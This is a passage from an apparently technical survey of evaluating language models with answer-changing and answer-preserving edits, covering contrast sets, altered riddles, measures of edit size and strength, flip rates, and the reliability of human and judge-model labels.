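| People | 93.7 | 86.5 | 88.2 |
| Always the most common answer | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 |

The bottom row is a real example of the model that answers yes to everything. It scores moderately well on paraphrases and very poorly on affirmative edits. A fine-tuned BERT had similar results, with 44.2 on paraphrases and 12.4 on affirmative edits, so its paraphrase score greatly overstated its ability. People also did worst on scope edits, but they scored 7 points lower on them than on paraphrases, compared with 17 points lower for the best model.

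About three in ten scope edits left the correct answer unchanged, which allows a cleaner comparison within one type of edit. Among questions the best model first answered correctly, it was right on 91.0% after a scope edit that preserved the answer and 63.2% after one that changed it. Ravichander and colleagues also report that the model changed its own answer in 43.5% of the 1,080 pairs where removing the negation changed the correct answer, which is in effect a required-flip rate.

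Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, found a much larger gap on an artificial task. Each item lists links between named things and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. Changing a single link can make the other candidate correct, and a search program checks that it does. Late in training, accuracy on the same 345 items was 96.8% after edits that preserved the answer and 20.9% after edits that changed it. If the answer-changing edits had merely confused the model, it would have guessed right about half the time. The much lower score suggests that it usually kept its old answer.

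Standard accuracy can improve while this fault gets worse. Jin and colleagues followed a small GPT-2 model as its training gradually replaced written reasoning steps with internal ones. Over ten passes through the training data, its accuracy on the original items rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But among the items it answered correctly in their original form, the share on which it made the required flip fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. A version that wrote out its reasoning made 72.5% of these flips. The models had at most about a billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't establish how often this happens in large models.

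### Altered versions of known problems

Large models are trained on many famous puzzles along with their solutions, so a puzzle's familiar wording is itself a cue to the solution. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over without any trick.

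Nine models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. The altered riddles are therefore easier for people, which makes this human comparison a better control than the one for contrast sets. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 91% assumed there was a trick.

The models behind the averages differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1% and GPT-5.4 from 91.1% to 43.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the results describe quick answers. They also may not hold for newer models.

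To check whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. That is good evidence for a shortcut, since general ability should help with both. The researchers accept that looking for a trick may be reasonable when a question is worded like a riddle, but they argue that the model is still responding to the question's form instead of its content. People who saw the same wording mostly answered the question as written.

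Two earlier collections of puzzles gave similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models scored near-perfectly on the originals but well below human level on the variants. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) pairs 97 puzzles with trivial versions, and every model did better on the originals.

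An edit that changes the correct answer exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut then gives a wrong answer. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), PhD students trained in mathematics wrote two edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. Both versions changed the answer, but the original method still worked on the simple version and failed on the hard one. The model o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. A simple version can catch a model that repeats a memorized answer, but it misses one that reapplies a memorized method.

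One of the original problems asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table were sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. Only two of the six orders put the middle person second, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

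However, the hard versions also require harder mathematics, so a competent solver would fail more of them too. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% to memorization, but with a sample that small, the 95% interval is 22% to 61%. The 16-point drop is therefore much weaker evidence of a shortcut than the drop on altered riddles, which are easier than the originals.

Programming tasks show the same problem. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) changed single words in 50 coding problems, such as "max" to "min", and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problem. A program that still passed had ignored the edit. By this measure, six models responded to the edit in 54% of cases. But a program can also fail the old tests because it is broken, and the models failed about 8 to 15% of the unedited problems, so the share of programs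 that correctly followed the edit must be lower than 54%.

It is unclear how far extended reasoning helps. Ismailov and Asanova found that reasoning models were no more responsive to changed words than ordinary models, and *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that override a changed condition and fall back on a familiar template. In tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap. Showing a model the original problem with its solution generally improved scores on altered school problems in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), but Huang and colleagues found that it could mislead models on their own hard versions.

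Some of the same models do well on edits that don't change the answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations, including scrambled syntax and unusual visual layouts, to mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, though several open-weight models did far worse. These problems are too different from riddles for an exact comparison, but testing GPT-5.4 only with these transformations would have given no warning of its 48-point drop on altered riddles.

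### What a paraphrase can show

A paraphrase has one clear practical advantage. If a rewording keeps the meaning and the model's answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and nobody has to know the correct answer to say so. An answer-changing edit usually requires someone to work out the new answer. There are exceptions, since the form of some edits guarantees how the answers are related. A model that says yes to both "Is X taller than Y?" and "Is Y taller than X?" has made an error whatever the heights are. (Two noes could both be right if X and Y are equally tall.)

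A paraphrase can also expose a shortcut if it removes the cue. The ratio of 1 in the earlier illustration assumed that the paraphrase kept the cue. Suppose a rewording removes it, and a model using the shortcut then keeps its answer with probability 0.60, while a model that understands the question keeps its answer with probability 0.95. A flip is then 0.40/0.05, or 8, times as likely from the model using the shortcut, which makes it almost as informative as an unflipped answer after the swap.

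In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) rewrote classic probability puzzles with new stories but the same mathematical structure. Models that were almost perfect on most of the familiar versions did over 20% worse on average on the disguised ones. Some of the stronger models recognized the source anyway, so the drop probably understates how much they relied on familiarity. But a new story may also make a problem harder to follow, which would inflate the drop.

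Avena and colleagues also wrote a version of the Monty Hall problem that reverses the answer. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a random unchosen door that hides a sheep and reveals the ordinary one. This was certain to happen if the contestant's door hides the wanted sheep, but had only a one-half chance if it hides the car. The first case is therefore twice as likely, and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, misled by the familiar cue that had helped them on the original.

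Code contains cues that rewording the text would not remove. Ismailov and Asanova deleted up to 90% of the words in their coding problems, and 85% of programs still passed the original tests. The function's name often revealed the task. When they replaced it with a neutral word, the median pass rate under deletion fell to 65%. Like a paraphrase, this edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it shows that the models were relying on the name.

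Rewording a question after an answer-changing edit can show why a model gets it wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* moves 64 of its trivial puzzles into new settings while keeping their logic. If a model fails a trivial puzzle but solves it in a new setting, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar text must have misled it.

### What passing a contrast test cannot show

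Failing a contrast test is more informative than passing one. If the new label is right, one failure proves that the model's boundary is wrong somewhere near the original question, while a pass proves only that it is right at the points tested. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", and treat consistency as an upper bound on how well the model's boundary matches the correct one. Adding another edited question to a set can turn a pass into a failure, but not the reverse.

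A model can pass a test designed to catch one shortcut by using another. For example, a model might answer yes to any question containing "taller" and no to any containing "shorter". It would correctly answer yes to "Is the Eiffel Tower taller than Big Ben?" and no when "shorter" replaces "taller". It would pass every such pair in which the first building is taller, but fail if someone swapped the names. If it passed 60 such pairs, the Wilson interval would put its failure rate below about 6%, but only for edits of that kind.

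### Opposite faults

Answer-changing edits reveal when a model responds too little to a question, and paraphrases reveal when it responds too much to the question's wording. The table shows how four imaginary models would behave on the question about the two towers.

| How the model answers | Names swapped (should flip) | Paraphrase (should not flip) |
|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | never flips | never flips |
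| Looks only at which words occur | never flips | may flip |
| Tosses a coin | flips half the time | flips half the time |
| Compares the heights | always flips | never flips |

Only the last model does well in both columns. The first is perfect on paraphrases but not on required flips, while the model that answers by coin toss makes half of the required flips without reading the question. A required flip is therefore better evidence of understanding when we also know the model is stable under paraphrase. A later section covers how to measure that stability.

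Correcting one fault can make the other worse. When Welbl and colleagues added edited, unanswerable questions to BERT's training data, the share of questions on which their search succeeded fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. Accuracy on ordinary unanswerable questions rose from 76.0% to 80.7%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 70.1% to 66.1%. BERT had become more likely to say that a question had no answer, sometimes when it did have one. A test using only questions with changed answers would have shown the improvement but not the drop in accuracy on answerable questions.

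## Writing the edits and checking their size and strength

To compare how a model responds to answer-changing and answer-preserving edits, researchers need to know each edit's size, which is how much of the text it changes, and its strength, which is how far it should move support from one answer to another. The two often differ, since replacing one word can reverse the correct answer and rewriting the whole question can leave it unchanged.

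### Ways to write an edit

Most edited questions come from one of six methods:

| Method | Original question | Edited question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rewriting | Did Deion Sanders ever win a World Series? | Did Deion Sanders ever play in a World Series? | no, then yes |
| Word substitution | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? | arguable |
| Moving along a scale | Do cats always land on their feet? | Do cats sometimes land on their feet? | no, then yes |
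| Added context | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | unknown, then no |
| "If" clause | Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan? | If global sea level were 4,000 meters higher, would it? | yes, then no |
| Free generation by a model | What is the mass of 25 grams of salt mixed into 1,000 grams of water? | The same, with 500 grams of water | 1,025 grams, then 525 grams |

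The Sanders question comes from the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, which were written by experts. Experts can aim an edit at a particular skill and notice when it makes a question ambiguous, but they are slow. Most of these edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Rewording a sentence about a pair of photographs took 30 seconds, while editing a film review took about seven minutes, including checks. Editing a sentence for the parser took 10 to 15 minutes, because few sentences allowed the right kind of change and the expert had to redo the grammatical annotation.

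Gardner and colleagues suggest that people write the answer-changing edits and leave the easier ones to software. They argue that a program usually can't change the correct answer reliably unless it can already do the task. That argument is weaker now that models can do many of these tasks, but it still applies to tasks hard enough to be worth testing.

Word substitution takes little effort and keeps the rest of the question intact. Hong and Roth replace a key term with a synonym or a broader term from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. A synonym should preserve the correct answer, but a broader term may not. For example, if "Do penguins fly?" becomes "Do birds fly?", the answer is no longer a clear no. So knowing that an edit is a word substitution isn't enough to tell whether the correct answer should change.

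The same is true of scales. Hong and Roth list 13 scales besides quantifiers, including frequency ("always" down to "never") and obligation ("must" down to "can"). Moving along a scale changes only a word or two in a known direction, and trying several steps can show roughly where the model's label switches. But the question has to contain a suitable word, and some steps don't change the meaning. For example, one scale consists only of "every" and "each", so swapping them produces a paraphrase.

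Added context can show whether a model uses a fact it has just read. In the tiger example, nobody could answer without the added information. In Hong and Roth's test set, however, the added context is one or two facts that the dataset lists as necessary for the answer, so the correct answer normally stays the same. If a model lacked one of these facts, adding it may correct a wrong answer, and a flip rate would count this improvement as an unwarranted flip.

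An "if" clause can reverse the answer to almost any question, and a model can't just recall the new answer from its training data. Hong and Roth had GPT-4 reverse the original answer, work out what would make the reversed answer true, and put that into the clause. It is hard to predict everything that would follow from the new premise. In one example from their prompt, the question is whether uninsured people would still be more likely to decline a CT scan if scans were free for everyone. The prompt's answer is no, but some uninsured people might still decline because they couldn't afford treatment afterwards.

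Free generation needs the fewest resources and gives the most varied questions, but it offers the least control. In their prompt for it, Hong and Roth asked for a follow-up question whose answer the writer could confidently guess from the model's first answer. They didn't ask for a small edit or a different answer.

Asking for a small edit helps less than one might expect. When Mayne and colleagues asked models to change a description so that their own prediction about income would flip, 97% of the edits worked, but many were far larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest edit that would work, only 36% did. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a similar trade-off in ordinary text. Models that first named the words behind their answer made smaller edits, but those edits flipped the answer less often.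 (Some generators keep searching until the answer flips, which a later section discusses.)

### Measuring size

The most common measure of size is word-level edit distance. It is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer text. Changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" replaces one word out of four, so the distance is 1/4, or 0.25. Kalyvas and colleagues subtract a distance of this kind from 1 and call the result closeness, which would be 0.75 here.

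The paraphrase "Can every bird fly?" has a distance of 0.75, though it does not change the correct answer. Inserting "not" into "Is 9 a number that is divisible by 3?" reverses the answer with a distance of only 0.10. In a 200-word passage, the same insertion would have a distance of about 0.005. Average distances are therefore hard to compare between datasets whose texts differ in length.

Edits of equal size can also differ in how often they flip a model's answer, even when none of them changes the correct answer. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, tested ten models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using five kinds of answer-preserving edit. The average character edit distance was 0.48 for paraphrases and 0.08 for changes of format. When they matched the edits by size, paraphrases and synonym substitutions still changed the models' answers 19.69 percentage points more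 often than reordering, reformatting or adding an irrelevant sentence.

Part of that gap may come from faulty paraphrases. A model with only 3 billion parameters wrote them and one with 7 billion checked them, while fixed rules produced the other edits. Either way, matching the edits by size did not make them equivalent.

Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, e(x), and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

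similarity = e(x) · e(x̃) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x̃)‖)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Embedding similarity tracks meaning better than edit distance does. For 313 pairs of original and reworded questions in *perturber*, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.57 with how often a judge model found that the two questions had the same meaning, compared with −0.37 for edit distance.

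However, embeddings respond weakly to negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity to the headline than they gave the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has a similar example with a long sentence about research grants. The original sentence had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "very well" added and 0.98 to its negation.

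The headline is an extreme case. Cao tested many sentence pairs that people had rated as almost identical in meaning, and the paraphrase scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time. But a measure that ranks a negation above a close paraphrase in nearly a quarter of cases can't be used to tell whether an edit has changed the answer.

Researchers often report perplexity too, which measures fluency instead of size. It is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a language model gives each token of the text:

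PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/40, the perplexity would be 40. Wang and colleagues calculate it with GPT-2 to check the edited texts from iFlip. A very high perplexity can be a sign of garbled text, but a low one does not always mean the text is good. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive passage had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest. Punctuation and length also affect the score (*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, 2026).

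Perplexity probably also penalizes "if" clauses, because they describe unlikely situations. The formula doesn't include the original question, so a fluent question on a different subject would get a good score.

### Strength

The results of Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the choice of words to edit matters more than their number. They asked ten models of different sizes to edit texts so that the models' own answers would flip. Larger models succeeded much more often (a correlation of 0.87 with model size), and more of their edits fell on the words that people had marked as evidence for the answer (0.78). But their edits stayed about as close to the original as those of smaller models (0.32).

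*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) measures strength directly on a scale from 0 to 3. One of its examples is the salt question, with the options 975, 1,000, 1,025 and 2,500 grams. In the table below, the change to 500 grams comes from the paper and the other edits are invented. Every edit replaces one word in a 20-word question, so the edit distance is always 0.05.

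| Edit | Effect on the answer | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| "student" becomes "pupil" | none | 0 (no or minimal change) |
| "water" becomes "seawater" | still 1,025 grams, though the salt already in the water may distract | 1 (small change) |
| "1,000" becomes "500" | 525 grams, which is not an option | 2 (moderately strong change) |
| "1,000" becomes "950" | 975 grams, which is an option | 3 (strong change) |

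An edit of strength 2 weakens or removes support for the original answer without clearly shifting that support to another option. The 500-gram version would need a new list of options to test whether a model gets the new answer, since every current option is wrong.

Le and colleagues took 96 questions from four multiple-choice datasets and had GPT-4o mini insert a mistake into each. One person rated the strength of all 96 edits. A second person rated 18 of them, and the agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.855. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) The researchers then tested three automatic measures against the first person's ratings:

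| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance (1 minus embedding similarity) | −0.096 |
| Change in surprisal | 0.066 |
| Judge model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.885 |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so the average surprisal of a text is the logarithm of its perplexity. The correlations come from 80 questions because the other 16 were used as worked examples for the judge. With 80 questions, any correlation between about −0.22 and 0.22 is compatible with no relationship. The interval for the judge's correlation runs from about 0.83 to 0.92.

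The judge had a considerable advantage because it received the rating guide, the worked examples and the original reasoning, while the other two measures used only the two versions of the text. The target ratings also reflected one person's opinion, and 18 double-rated items are too few to show how widely others would share it. Still, the gap is so large that neither of the other measures seems usable as a substitute for strength.

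With strengths assigned, Le and colleagues calculated a separate flip rate for each level s:

FR(s) = flips among edits of strength s / number of edits of strength s

They call FR(3) responsive self-consistency. A higher value is better, because a model should change its answer after a strong edit. FR(0) measures robust self-consistency, and a lower value is better because the edit gives the model no reason to change its answer. They tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Flip rates generally rose with edit strength, and most of the models had a high FR(3) when the question was edited, but FR(0) was often above 20%.

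One question compared the mass of a liter of feathers with that of a liter of iron nails. An edit changed this to two liters of nails, which makes the same answer more obvious, but a model switched from answering that the feathers weigh less to answering that they weigh more. FR(0) therefore covers changes of fact that leave the correct answer the same, as well as paraphrases. It may also be too high if the judge gave a 0 to some edits that changed the correct answer.

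Le and colleagues subtract FR(0) from FR(3) to get an overall score. For edited questions, the score ranged from 12.6 points for the smallest Llama model on sports questions to 68.5 for Llama 3 8B on science questions. Llama 3 8B flipped on 84% of strong edits, so it must have flipped on about 16% of the weakest. A model with rates of 69% and 0% would get nearly the same score, so both rates are worth reporting.

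These rates are similar to the required-flip and unwarranted-flip rates but not identical, because the raters judged an edit's strength by how much it disturbed the model's original reasoning and answer, which could be wrong. For example, one model had reasoned that bacon left too long on a hot stove fills with bacteria. An edit that weakens support for a wrong answer like that may count as strong even though the correct answer has not changed.

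The same scale can show when a published test was too weak. In 2025, Tutek and colleagues built a dataset by having one model put a mistake into one step of another model's written reasoning, to see whether the answer would change. In one item about wearing sandals in snow, the step "Snow is cold, and it can be slippery" became a claim that snow is warm and sticky. The next step still warned of cold, wet feet, so the original answer kept most of its support. Le and colleagues had their judge rate these single-step edits, and in every dataset more than half had a strength of 0 or 1. For most of the models, fewer than 10% had a strength of 3. A model that keeps its answer after such edits may not be using its written reasoning, or the edits may not have changed anything important.

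### Writing matched pairs

Each answer-changing edit should be paired with an answer-preserving edit of the same size to the same question, because a required flip is better evidence when the model also keeps its answer under edits that don't change the correct one.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) used a similar design for logic problems. They translated each problem into formal logic and changed one operator, such as "or" to "and". A solver program then determined whether the correct answer had changed, and a model translated the edited problem back into English. The same small operations therefore produced both edits that changed the answer and edits that preserved it.

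On one set of problems, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose by 3.6 points after answer-preserving edits and fell by 23.3 points after answer-changing ones. In 28% of the answer-changing cases, the model gave the answer that was correct before the edit. Not every problem allowed both kinds of edit, so the two accuracy changes come from partly different problems. A fully matched test would use only the problems that allow both.

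Ordinary questions can be matched by hand. The following edits are to "Is the Eiffel Tower taller than Big Ben?", for which the correct answer is yes:

| Pair | Edited question | Edit distance | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | Is the Eiffel Tower shorter than Big Ben? | 0.13 | no |
| One word | Is the Eiffel Tower higher than Big Ben? | 0.13 | yes |
| Swapped names | Is Big Ben taller than the Eiffel Tower? | 0.75 | no |
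| Swapped names | Is Big Ben shorter than the Eiffel Tower? | 0.88 | yes |

A model that relies only on the words "taller" and "shorter" could get both one-word edits right, so the swapped pair is there to detect such a model.

A researcher could build a whole set of edits this way:

1. Choose the types of edit in advance, based on what the questions are meant to test. Gardner and colleagues recommend this because sorting errors into types afterwards is less reliable.
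2. For each original question and type, write one answer-changing and one answer-preserving edit. Where possible, change the same part of the question and the same number of words.
3. Before running the model, record the type, the edit distance, the intended effect and the intended new answer. Have someone else rate the strength without seeing the intended effect, and rewrite any answer-changing edit rated below 3 and any answer-preserving edit rated above 0.
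4. If the sizes still differ, match them across the whole set. Zhang and Guo sorted their edits into ten bins by edit distance and kept equal numbers of each kind from every bin. (A later section covers matching paraphrases by the number of tokens changed.)
5. Report the required-flip rate and the unwarranted-flip rate for each type of edit, with the number of edits behind each.

The last step needs enough edits of each type. In their contrast sets about the order of events, Gardner and colleagues found that a model was right on 66.5% of edits that changed the order in which the events appeared and 60.0% of edits that replaced a conjunction, such as "once" with "before". There were only roughly 196 and 96 of these edits, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 18 points, and the two types may be equally hard. Estimating each rate to within 10 points takes about 100 edits.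 Six types with both effects would therefore need around 1,200 edits, or 20 to 60 hours of work at one to three minutes each.

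## Deciding what the right answer to the edited question is

The answer an editor has in mind for an edited question may not be the correct one. For example, an editor might change "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" and expect the answer to change from yes to no. That editor would consider a flip to no required. Someone thinking of a short sprint might say the answer is still yes and consider the same flip unwarranted. The edited question needs its own label before the flip can be judged right or wrong.

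Researchers need the correct label for an edited question if they report required flips, unwarranted flips or accuracy, but not if they only want to describe a model's behaviour. In Hong and Roth's study, for example, participants saw a "robot's" answer to one question and predicted its answer to an edited one. They were told to ignore their own view of the correct answer, and a prediction counted as right if it matched the robot's answer, even when the robot was wrong.

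### How wrong labels distort the rates

Model 1 in the earlier example flipped on 36 of 60 answer-changing edits and 6 of 40 answer-preserving ones. The table shows what a researcher would report for this model under some hypothetical labelling errors.

| Source of labels | Error | Required-flip rate | Unwarranted-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | none | 36/60 = 0.60 | 6/40 = 0.15 |
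| Editor's intention | 20 edits meant to change the answer did not | 39/80 = 0.49 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| People or an independent model | 10 errors in each direction, unrelated to Model 1's answers | 32/60 = 0.53 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | misses 20 changes that Model 1 also missed | 36/40 = 0.90 | 6/60 = 0.10 |
| Model 1 itself | its own answers serve as the labels | 42/42 = 1.00 | 0/58 = 0.00 |

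The label flip rate is 0.42 in every row, but the two separate rates vary widely. Failed edits make the model look less responsive than it is, because it gets no credit for correctly keeping its answer. Labelling errors unrelated to the model's own bring the two rates closer together. Errors that the labeller shares with the model are worse, because they hide the model's failures. A classifier trained on the same data as the model may well rely on the same shortcuts. A model that labels its own test questions gets a perfect score however bad its answers are. This can happen by accident when one model writes the edits, labels them and is then tested on them.

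### What people find when they check edits

Chen and colleagues based the flip rates in *DISCO* on a human check of 510 edits. Three people labelled each edited pair of sentences without seeing the original, and the majority decided. They chose the intended label for 82.6% of the edits in a comparison set written by people and 83.1% of GPT-3's edits, so the intended label was wrong about one time in six in both sets. The GPT-3 edits with wrong intended labels had already passed a filter based on a fine-tuned classifier.

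The soft label flip rate is enough to separate edits that change the answer from edits that preserve it. It was lower for the human edits (88.2%) than for GPT-3's (93.3%). Many of the remaining errors were on the border between contradiction and neutral, which Chen and colleagues consider blurred. When people tried to turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, they got the intended label only 73% of the time.

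Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, used crowdworkers to build a dataset of edited yes/no questions. The workers tried to reverse the answer to a question about a passage by adding or removing up to four words. Three workers then answered each new question with yes, no or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph". The researchers dropped any question that lacked a clear majority or that most workers thought unanswerable. Because these workers could see other versions of the same question, the researchers had each remaining question answered again on its own and dropped any that produced further disagreement. This left about 17,000 questions based on 4,000 originals.

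A flip-rate study could also drop questions that people disagree about. But these questions often lie near the correct boundary, which the edits are meant to probe. Without them, the flip rate covers only the clearer cases, so researchers should report how many questions they dropped.

Automatic labels for questions can be much less accurate. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, chose the new answer first and had a model write a question to fit it. When they checked 100 results by hand, they found that in 30% the passage didn't answer the question or the answer was wrong. They then kept only questions for which at least five of six models gave the intended answer, but 25% were still faulty. The six models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

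Filters can also remove good questions. *CATfOOD* (2023) describes a filter that checks whether a generated question is relevant to its passage, and warns that this filter may discard complex questions that have an answer.

If code can compute the answer, the label can be far more reliable. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a mathematics problem into a template and a program that calculates the answer for any numbers put into the template. Experts checked the resulting problems by solving them without seeing the code. They accepted all 220 problems that kept the original calculation. When the edit changed the calculation, they accepted 75.4% of 2,299 problems at first and 95.1% after repairs. Some of the rejected problems had two possible readings, and the program had computed the answer for only one.

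### Judge models and "Truth or Twist?"

Labelling large sets of edits by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a judge model instead. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues tested which judges agree best with people. Five models from the Qwen and Llama families used two prompting methods to edit news articles (AG News), sentences from film reviews (SST2) and sentence pairs for natural language inference (SNLI). Fifteen models served as judges. Some judges were the model that had written the edits, or came from the same family. Others were distilled models, which had the generator's architecture but had learned from a stronger model's output. The rest were independent of the generator, and some of these were fine-tuned on the dataset in question.

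Ninety native English speakers labelled each generator's edits of 45 randomly chosen texts per dataset, with at least two people labelling each edit. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55. On a balanced yes/no task, this would mean two people agree about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers counted how often each kind of judge came closest to the people's flip rate and how often it was furthest away. The ratio of closest to furthest was 2.17 for independent judges without fine-tuning, 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for independent judges with fine-tuning. The best judge was still off by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

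The signs in the paper's table of differences are the reverse of the definition in its text, which is the judge's rate minus the people's. People found that 100% of the SNLI edits had changed the label, and one judge's difference there is +44.20, which under that definition would give the judge an impossible rate of 144%. The differences must be the people's rate minus the judge's, so this judge's rate was 55.8%. A positive difference therefore means that the judge found too few flips.

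An appendix gives the judges' rates for the texts in the human study. Averaged over the five generators and two prompting methods, the percentages of edits judged to have changed the label are as follows:

| Who labelled the edits | AG News | SST2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 58 | 100 |
| Phi4-14B (independent) | 52 | 86 | 69 |
| Mistral Large (independent) | 49 | 79 | 68 |
| The generator itself | 48 | 85 | 70 |
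| BERT (independent, fine-tuned) | 29 | 80 | 70 |
| RoBERTa (independent, fine-tuned) | 30 | 81 | 63 |

(A few of the underlying figures, such as 60.20%, can't be shares of 45 texts and probably come from larger sets.)

The fine-tuned judges' results differed from people's much more than the other judges' did on news, but not on the other two datasets. Yet BERT was the best of the 15 judges at classifying unedited news articles, scoring 95 against 80 for Phi4-14B. BERT had probably learned which words are typical of each topic, and so kept the old label when an edit left most of those words in place. High accuracy on unedited texts is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge on edited ones.

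On average, the generators judged their own edits almost the same way as the independent judges did. The study therefore gives better evidence against using fine-tuned judges, at least on news, than for using a judge independent of the generator. An independent judge is still the safer choice when the generator is also the model under test, for the reason in the last row of the earlier table.

The comparison is also limited to overall rates, so a judge and the participants could both find that 60% of edits changed the label but disagree about which ones. A researcher who needs separate rates for required and unwarranted flips should check agreement item by item.

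The human labels may be part of the problem too. On SNLI, participants judged that every edit had changed the label in all ten sets of 45. Chen and colleagues also edited SNLI texts and found that 93% of the edits changed the label, even after filtering. If 93% were the true share, a set of 45 would contain no failures only about 4% of the time, so ten such sets in a row are hard to believe. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that inserted keywords swayed the participants. The instructions may also have misled them, because they described the study as a test of how people simulate a model's behaviour and called the edited texts "explanations". Human error therefore probably accounts for some of the 22.78-point gap.

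### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct its overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to do this for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the same arithmetic works for edits. Let s be the true share of edits that change the correct answer. Let q₁ be the share of these that the judge recognizes, and q₀ the share of answer-preserving edits that it recognizes. The judge then reports a share of

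p = s · q₁ + (1 − s)(1 − q₀)

and solving for s gives

s = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a judge reports 0.66 when the true share is 0.60, and 0.84 when it is 0.90. It overestimates shares below 0.75 and underestimates shares above it. A researcher can also correct the required-flip and unwarranted-flip rates by applying the formula separately to the pairs on which the model flipped and those on which it did not.

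People have to label a sample to estimate q₁ and q₀. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. But Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small. This quantity is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models can reverse which one appears better. A judge's error rates may likewise differ between edits from different generators, or between flipped and unflipped pairs, so each group needs its own human-labelled sample.

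### Questions with no agreed answer

Some edits leave a text without a single right label. In an example from *Truth or Twist?*, a model inserted financial terms into a sports report to turn it into business news. In the edited report, a famous baseball pitcher strikes out 14 "deals" and his team ends a losing streak "in the stock market". One judge went back and forth before choosing business, but either label is reasonable. Participants in the study could report that more than one label applied, but they still had to pick one.

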